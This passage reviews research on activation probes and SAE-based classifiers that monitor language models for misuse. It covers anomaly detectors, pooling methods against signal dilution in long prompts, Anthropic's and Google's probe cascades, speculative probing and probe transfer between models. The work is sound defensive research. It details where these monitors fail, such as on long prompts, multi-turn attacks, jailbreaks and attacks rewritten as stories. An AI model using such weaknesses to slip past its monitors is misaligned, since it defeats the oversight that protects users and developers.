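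The detectors might also work with fewer layers. Setting one layer's inputs to zero lowered the scores of detectors on raw activations from Gemma 3 4B by at most 4.4 points on a stricter measure of accuracy, so the layers seem to contain much of the same information.

A poor choice of features can cancel the SAE's advantage. Keeping the features with the largest total activation lowered the recurrent detector's macro F1 on Gemma 3 4B to 87.4%. Keeping each token's own 150 strongest features helped the convolutional network, but required about 54,000 input columns and made all three detectors larger than their raw-activation versions.

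The detectors also worked on text that Gemma wrote. These responses had no labels for individual tokens, so the researchers measured the share of tokens that the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about. For Gemma 3 4B, the transformer scored higher with SAE features (96.3% against 88.3%), the convolutional network scored higher with raw activations (95.1% against 90.4%), and the recurrent network reached 95.3% with both. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

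SAE features make the inputs easier to inspect, but on accuracy alone, the results support a September 2026 guide from the company that built Rakuten's detector. According to Mallagundla and Patel, the guide recommends against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance.

### Learning only from safe examples

All the classifiers so far need labelled examples of what they should detect, and a new kind of attack may look quite different from them. Chen and colleagues therefore also built detectors that learn what safe exchanges look like and flag anything unusual. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, used 80% of them for fitting, and trained an SAE on the same kind of data. Their simpler detector works as follows:

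1. Encode each safe example as SAE features z.
2. Sort the examples into between 50 and 200 clusters and calculate the average features μ of each one.
3. Find the set M of features that are active in the most safe examples, keeping between 25 and 400 of them.
4. For a new example, find the nearest cluster and compute s = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, with the sum over the features in M.
5. Flag the example if s exceeds a threshold.

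Suppose M contains two features and the nearest cluster has averages of 4 and 1. An example with values 4.5 and 1 scores 0.5, while one with values 9 and 3 scores 7. If the second example also strongly activates a rare feature for poisons, its score does not change, because that feature is not in M.

The detector therefore responds when common features activate with unusual strength. Chen and colleagues compared the features in M that were usually active for safe and unsafe examples in the same cluster, and found a median overlap of at least 94% for every model. A reviewer who looked up the active features would often see the same list for both, so this detector loses much of the readability that is normally a reason to use SAE features.

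A second detector learns a separate set of features for each cluster and, on four of the six models, also slightly adjusts the SAE. It scores each example by its reconstruction error, which should be larger for examples unlike the safe ones. The researchers compared both detectors with methods that model the distribution of raw activations. A Gaussian mixture, for instance, describes the safe activations as several overlapping clouds and flags points that are improbable under all of them. The averages below cover the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

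| Method | Input | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to cluster average | SAE features | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| Reconstruction error | SAE features and activations | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Single Gaussian | Raw activations | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| Linear classifier trained with unsafe labels | SAE features | 0.986 | 94.3% |

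The Gaussian mixture on raw activations nearly matched the better SAE detector, so learning without unsafe examples doesn't require an SAE. The ordinary SAE classifier, which was trained with unsafe labels, far outperformed all four detectors. Leaving one type of harm out of that classifier's training data would be a more relevant test, since the detectors are meant for attacks that nobody has labelled yet.

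Sparsity helped some versions of the method. One existing detector that measures distances to several centres averaged an AUROC of 0.692 with a learned representation of the raw activations and 0.806 with SAE features. In the simpler of the new detectors, restricting the score to M raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Giving each cluster its own set of most frequent features lowered average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

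The detectors also depended partly on unsafe labels. Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. For Ministral 8B, the simpler detector scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. Someone with only safe data would have had no direct way to know how many clusters to use.

Unfamiliar harmless text caused a more serious problem for the simpler detector. When the researchers added two harmless datasets absent from training, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones.

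To correct this, the researchers rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. This raised the simpler detector's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. But 1% amounts to roughly 3,100 unsafe and 540 harmless examples, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their dishonesty and spam probes on no more than 150 positive examples. With that many labels, the natural comparison is an ordinary raw-activation probe trained on the same examples.

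## Handling long prompts in misuse monitors at Anthropic and Google

A harmful request may take up only a small part of a long prompt. For example, someone might paste several software repositories into a chat and then ask in one line for help attacking a server. That line will barely change the score of a probe that averages over the whole prompt, but a probe that reacts to any suspicious token will raise false alarms on long harmless prompts. Anthropic and Google have both tested probes meant to avoid these errors, and Google has used its results in monitors for its Gemini language models.

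None of the main comparisons in this section includes an SAE classifier, so they are only indirect evidence that raw-activation probes outperform one. They show how much better pooling can improve these probes, and therefore how strong a baseline an SAE classifier would have to beat. But most of these pooling methods don't require raw activations. They could also be applied to an SAE classifier's token scores, and might improve it just as much.

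### How a short signal gets lost

Suppose a probe gives each token a score, with higher scores for more harmful text. A prompt has 10,000 tokens that all score −1, except for 20 adjacent tokens that score +5. The mean is

(9,980 × (−1) + 20 × 5) / 10,000 = −0.988,

which is almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt. This effect is called signal dilution.

The simplest remedy is to take the highest token score. A windowed probe instead averages the scores in every run of, for example, 10 adjacent tokens and takes the highest average. An exponential moving average updates a running value m at each token,

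mₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the token's score and α is the weight of the newest token. The probe then takes the highest value that m reaches. The table compares these methods on the prompt above and on one with a single stray token at +5.

| Pooling | 20 adjacent tokens at +5 | One stray token at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.988 | −0.999 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | about 5 | 2 |
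| Best 10-token window | 5 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, every method except the mean flags the harmful passage, but only the mean and the window do not flag the stray token. With α = 0.5, the newest token's score makes up half of the moving average, so the average mostly reflects the last few tokens.

Any method that takes a maximum is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. If each token has an independent chance q of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of n tokens causes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1 in a million, that is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a threshold that works on short prompts may fail on long ones.

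### Anthropic's probes for requests about biological weapons

Anthropic protects some of its models with constitutional classifiers, which are separate language models trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. These add considerable cost; using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, makes Sonnet about 25% more expensive to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper classifiers that reuse the protected model's computation.

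They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts and disguised many of them with jailbreaks, ciphers or other languages. The harmful test examples included about 4,000 dangerous questions in familiar and unfamiliar disguises, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a Claude model in tests by outside attackers. Many of the harmless examples looked dangerous, so the classifiers would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on these examples.

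The researchers tested three linear probes:

- The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens and scores the result.
- The moving-average probe uses the same training method, but scores each token separately and takes the highest moving average, with α = 0.5.
- The suffix probe appends a request to judge whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the last token of this added text.

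The moving-average probe converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging. In the example above, one stray token would raise its result from 0.27 to 0.63, so the probe is also sensitive to such tokens.

The suffix probe is a prompted probe, like those Tillman and Mossing tested on GPT-4o, but it adds a suffix to the original conversation instead of quoting the conversation in a new message. The suffix ends with "The dialog was", so the model's next word would be its verdict.

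For comparison, the team trained language models of several sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family as dedicated classifiers. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that uses a logarithmic scale for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

The percentages below are each method's compute as a share of the compute needed to run the protected model. The figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the model's architecture.

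| Method | Added compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a dedicated classifier costing 25% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |

The mean and moving-average probes differ only in how they pool tokens at test time. Changing the pooling was enough to take a probe from performing worse than the smallest dedicated classifier to performing better than one that uses about 20 times as much compute as the probe. It also performed about as well as asking the model a question, without the computation and delay of processing extra text.

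### Retraining one layer

A linear probe can use only information that is easy to read from an activation. To give a classifier more flexibility, Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's last layer. The model runs normally up to that layer, where the computation splits. The original layer continues the conversation, while the retrained copy completes the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The retraining can't affect the model's ordinary answers because the original layer is unchanged.

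This classifier slightly outperformed the dedicated classifier with 25% overhead and came close to a full-size model trained for the task. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement, perhaps because the earlier layers had already computed most of the information needed for classification.

The partly retrained classifiers did much worse on new examples from the training distribution than fully trained ones with similar test performance. The researchers suggest that a larger model's existing representations help a classifier generalise to unfamiliar prompts. A developer who chooses a classifier only by its results on familiar data could therefore pick a small dedicated model that does worse in practice.

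### What a cascade costs

A probe that isn't accurate enough on its own can still decide which prompts a more expensive classifier should check. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage treats every prompt below a threshold as harmless and sends the rest to a full-size language model. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the cost is approximately

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

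where f is the share of harmless prompts sent to the second stage. If a probe costs 0.1% of the full model's compute and passes on 5% of traffic to a second model costing 100%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. That is about 20 times cheaper than checking everything with the larger model.

In the experiments, the best cascades used the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage and cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally better, but the probe was better when the total compute budget was below 5%, probably because it leaves more compute for the second stage. By the formula, with a 5% budget, a retrained layer that uses 4.25% leaves enough to send only 0.75% of harmless traffic to the second stage, while a probe that uses 0.1% leaves enough to send 4.9%.

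Some cascades performed slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. This can happen when the two stages make different mistakes, because a harmless prompt causes a false alarm only if both stages misclassify it. However, a harmful prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second. None of these studies establishes that probes or cascades can withstand attackers who try to evade them.

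Anthropic's researchers developed the approach further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's probes use activations from every layer, whereas Google's use only one. Using every layer can give a probe more information, but it also multiplies the amount of training data. The Anthropic paper therefore recommends recomputing the activations during training, while Google stores them on disk.

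### Google's attention, MultiMax and windowed probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which approached the model's limit of about a million tokens. Attackers' requests can closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

The team compared several ways to combine evidence from different tokens. Except for the simplest linear probes, each probe first passes every activation xⱼ from a middle layer through a small neural network to get a shorter vector yⱼ. The attention probe then computes

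f = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)],

where h runs over several "heads". As in the single-head probe tested on the 113 datasets, qₕ weights the tokens and vₕ scores them, but different heads can look for different kinds of evidence.

Attention reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose qₕ · yⱼ is 5 higher for each of 10 harmful tokens than for every other token, so the head gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of any other. The harmful tokens then get 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.16% in a prompt of 900,000.

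The MultiMax probe avoids this by taking each head's highest score and adding up the results:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

A million harmless tokens can't dilute a high score here, but any one of them can cause a false alarm. To make this less likely, the team combined attention with short windows. If aⱼ is a token's attention weight and sⱼ its score, each head computes an average for every window of 10 tokens,

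window average at t = Σ aⱼ sⱼ / Σ aⱼ, with both sums over tokens t − 9 to t,

and keeps the highest. Attention lets the probe emphasise the informative words within a window, while text outside the window can't dilute the result. Kramár and colleagues call this the "max of rolling means" attention probe and chose a version with 10 heads for most of their further experiments.

A service can also update an ordinary attention probe as each new token arrives, without storing the earlier tokens. For one head, let A be the current weighted average and Z the sum of the weights so far. A new token with weight z and score s changes them to

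Z′ = Z + z and A′ = A + (z / Z′)(s − A).

An attention probe needs the same amount of computation per token regardless of text length, so it is practical to run even on very long prompts, but getting accurate results on them is difficult.

### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 examples in their training mixture: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations in which an attack develops over several turns. They left out long prompts because training on them took far more compute.

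For each type of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also used validation data to choose the decision thresholds. The validation and test sets contained different kinds of prompts. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation set but were all about coding in the test set.

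The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding related software repositories to coding requests from real users, with personal information removed. They made long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The first four rows below give the percentage of harmless prompts that each method flagged, and the next five give the percentage of attacks it missed.

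| Test data | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Windowed attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
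| Short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted overall error | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed 88%. The attention probe also flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although the paper at one point describes its problem on long prompts as overtriggering. The moving-average probe caught almost all the long attacks but raised far more false alarms. The windowed attention probe missed fewer long attacks than the mean and attention probes and raised fewer false alarms than the moving-average probe, making it the best compromise on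 long prompts among the probes in the table.

The moving-average probe did poorly overall at Google but well at Anthropic. Google set its thresholds using short prompts, and the maximum over a million tokens will often exceed such a threshold by chance. Anthropic's comparison used a measure that covers many thresholds, which hides this problem. The studies also differed in subject and data, so they don't show how the probe would compare under equal conditions.

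MultiMax was also unreliable on long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them, compared with 8% for the version in the table. When the researchers trained an attention probe normally and switched its pooling to MultiMax only at test time, it flagged 44%. But training with windowed attention and testing with MultiMax gave an overall error of 2.5%, slightly lower than using windows for both. The team preferred the fully windowed probe because its results varied less between training runs.

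To check whether lucky training runs could explain the differences, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 versions of each probe and selected the one with the lowest validation error. The windowed probe beat both linear probes in every comparison and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of them. This is good evidence that the design matters on these test sets, but it doesn't account for the small size of some sets. Nearly all the error rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that there were only 231 such prompts. The rates for harmless security conversations similarly suggest a set of 61.

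Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. Its overall error was 2.4%, and it missed 1.3% of long attacks. But training cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. Windowed attention did nearly as well with short training prompts, which makes it much more practical for teams that must retrain their monitors often.

The overall error is only a rough guide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 10 times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on security questions. Applying these weights once to each row of the table gives the windowed probe an error of about 4.2%. The published figure is 2.6%, so it must have been calculated with a different grouping or weighting of the data.

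The ranking also depends on the weights. According to the paper, a probe outperformed all the language models, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower overall errors than every probe. When the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, two windowed probes came first. One of them, the windowed probe from the table, then flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. For a service that receives a million ordinary short prompts a day, that would mean about 5,000 fewer false alarms a day.

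### Searching for better probes automatically

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. They started it with an attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

An early design resembled MultiMax but gave each head a learned weight. The final design used both the highest and the lowest score of each head, and learned gates that could strengthen or weaken individual scores. After the team retrained it on the same mixture as the other probes, its overall error was 2.5%, against 3.5% for the ordinary attention probe and 2.6% for windowed attention. It beat the windowed probe in about half of the resampled comparisons, so neither was clearly better.

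AlphaEvolve never trained its probes on long prompts, but it used errors on some of them to decide which designs to keep, an advantage the other designs did not have. The researchers suspect that part of the apparent progress during the search came from random variation between training runs, since the final improvement was smaller than it had appeared during the search. Testing each design with several random starting points reduced this noise.

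To see whether the designs work outside cybersecurity, the team tested them on a selection of short classification tasks from the study of 113 datasets, using the same Gemma 2 9B model. Windows brought no benefit on these short texts. Windowed attention had a median AUROC of 0.979, while the ordinary multi-head attention probe and AlphaEvolve's final design both had 0.983. Logistic regression had 0.951.

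This experiment compares Google's new attention probe with one from Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tested SAE classifiers. On a task about everyday moral judgements, Google's probe scored 0.94 and the earlier one scored 0.86. Kramár and colleagues think the small neural network in front of the attention step may explain the gain. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE classifiers rarely beat even the simpler probes, so they would probably have done worse against Google's, but nobody gave them a similar network or multi-head attention.

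### Sending doubtful prompts to Gemini

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It treats prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini. This saves compute on both the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, whereas Anthropic's cascade sends every high-scoring prompt to the larger model.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with Gemini checking every prompt. They then calculate how many errors would be added by letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompts or flag the highest-scoring ones. If clearing the lowest 1,000 would add one error and flagging the highest 1,000 would add 20, it is better to let the probe clear the low-scoring prompts first. Repeating this comparison gives the lowest error for each level of cost. Letting the probe decide some prompts can even reduce the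 number of errors.

In the main results, the best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. By Anthropic's formula, this would cost about 8% as much as using Flash for every prompt, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. An appendix says that what seems to be the same cascade sent only about 3% of prompts to Flash, so its exact cost is unclear. The paper also reports that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash roughly 2% of prompts if every prompt cost the same to check.

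The error bars overlap, so these results are stronger evidence that a cascade saves money than that it is more accurate than Flash. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage was worse at every cost level, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answered.

Google used these findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The deployment shows that probes are practical enough for a large service, but the paper does not give figures for how many prompts they flag or how often those flags are correct.

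### When the whole conversation matters

Concentrating on a few tokens works well when a harmful request occupies a small part of a prompt, but less well when the label depends on the whole conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as for medical care or large investments. They focused on raw-activation probes because earlier work had cast doubt on whether SAEs were reliable for monitoring.

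They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. Removing these probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. A softmax probe resembles an attention probe but weights each token by its own score, so it has no separate vector q to learn. Max pooling and a 40-token window did worse overall, although they nearly matched the best methods on a set of medical dialogues. Probes that used only the last token did poorly throughout.

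Attention was only slightly better than the mean here, and with little training data the mean was better. These texts had at most about 4,000 tokens, so dilution was much less severe than in Google's million-token prompts. Evidence was also spread more widely. In one example, the probe classified a harmless question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not once the word "emergency" was removed. A probe that used only the highest-scoring words would be even more vulnerable to such errors.

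Dilution still occurred in some cases. The attention probe gave a lower score to a request for instructions on harassing people when a harmless request for a travel plan came first.

The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter rather than the only monitor.

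Their cascade sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the language model's score with the probe's. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of the conversations worked as well as using it on all of them. Even a language model that did worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

This selection rule depends on the balance of the test data. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was roughly where the two groups met. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would lie among ordinary harmless conversations, and the language model would mostly check those. Google's two thresholds suit a real service better because Google sets them according to the expected costs of errors.

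Probes did considerably better when their training data included examples from the domains where they would be used. Adding only 32 labelled conversations from the test domains to the synthetic training data improved performance, and with more, the probe outperformed even a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. For a developer with access to real traffic, labelling a small sample may help more than choosing between attention and mean pooling.

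### Reusing the layer that drafts tokens

A more recent method puts a small transformer layer to a second use. Many services speed up generation by speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" module guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, use this module as a classifier:

1. The main model and the draft module process the text as usual and store their intermediate results.
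2. The monitor gives the draft module one or more learned vectors in place of further tokens.
3. The module uses its attention mechanism to gather information from the stored results for the whole text.
4. A linear classifier reads the module's output.

Training changes only the added vectors and the linear classifier. The method resembles a suffix probe, except that the learned vectors replace the written question and only the draft module has to process them.

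In one test, researchers inserted passages containing personal information into half of a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens. A small neural network that classified the documents from the averaged activations of Qwen 3.5 9B was 72% accurate. MultiMax and speculative probing both reached 100%, although there were only 100 test documents. Averaging can therefore dilute the signal enough to cause errors even in texts far shorter than Google's long prompts.

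Zhang and colleagues then compared the methods on four language models and four tasks: contradictory instructions, repetitive reasoning, reasoning that explores several possibilities, and unsafe prompts in several languages. They report that speculative probing matched or beat MultiMax in eight of the 16 combinations of model and task. That count uses whichever version had the best test results, out of three with one, two or five learned vectors. The one-vector version, which they recommend as the default, beat MultiMax in six.

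The one-vector version was less accurate than MultiMax on all four models at classifying unsafe prompts, the task closest to misuse detection. On Qwen 3.5 9B, for instance, its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for MultiMax. Most of these prompts had fewer than 50 tokens, so the task provides little evidence about performance on long inputs.

The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues tested that model's safety probes on a different dataset without retraining them. MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while speculative probing with two vectors rose from 78.2% to 79.0%. This result matters for monitors used on unfamiliar prompts, but it comes from one model and one new dataset.

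The method from Zhang and colleagues saves only a modest amount of computation over MultiMax in absolute terms, since MultiMax needs about 400,000 multiplications per token for Qwen 3.5 9B, while the model itself needs roughly 9 billion. They also compared the two methods' computation using formulas rather than measured running times. The stronger argument for their method is that it can relate different parts of a text to each other, which MultiMax can't do because it scores each token separately.

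### Replacing the model behind a probe

A company that uses probes in a product also has to replace them when it replaces the model, because the directions in one model's activations have no fixed meaning in another's. Bakker and Louizos (2026) demonstrated this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same size. Probes trained on one model and applied to the other had an average AUROC of 0.48 on factual questions, slightly below chance.

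Their solution is to describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For each model, they combine the activations from all layers into one long vector g and calculate

r(i) = arccos [g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖)],

which is the angle between the text x and anchor aᵢ. With 600 anchors, every model produces a list of 600 angles in the same order, so one classifier can use the lists from different models. A new model only has to process the anchors once, without any new labels.

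Bakker and Louizos tested this on models' responses to possibly unsafe prompts, averaging the angles over all tokens of each response. On the BeaverTails dataset, a conventional probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.965 when trained and tested on the same model, and an anchored probe had 0.949. The anchored probe's AUROC fell to 0.811 on average when it was applied to a different model, but rose to 0.864 when the source model was the one whose probe had transferred best to other known models.

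The loss was larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, where the anchored probe caught 82% of unsafe responses from the model it was trained on but only 55% from other models, or 64% with the better source model. A transferred probe might serve temporarily as the first stage of a cascade after a model update, but the developer would still need labelled examples from the new model to restore the probe's performance.
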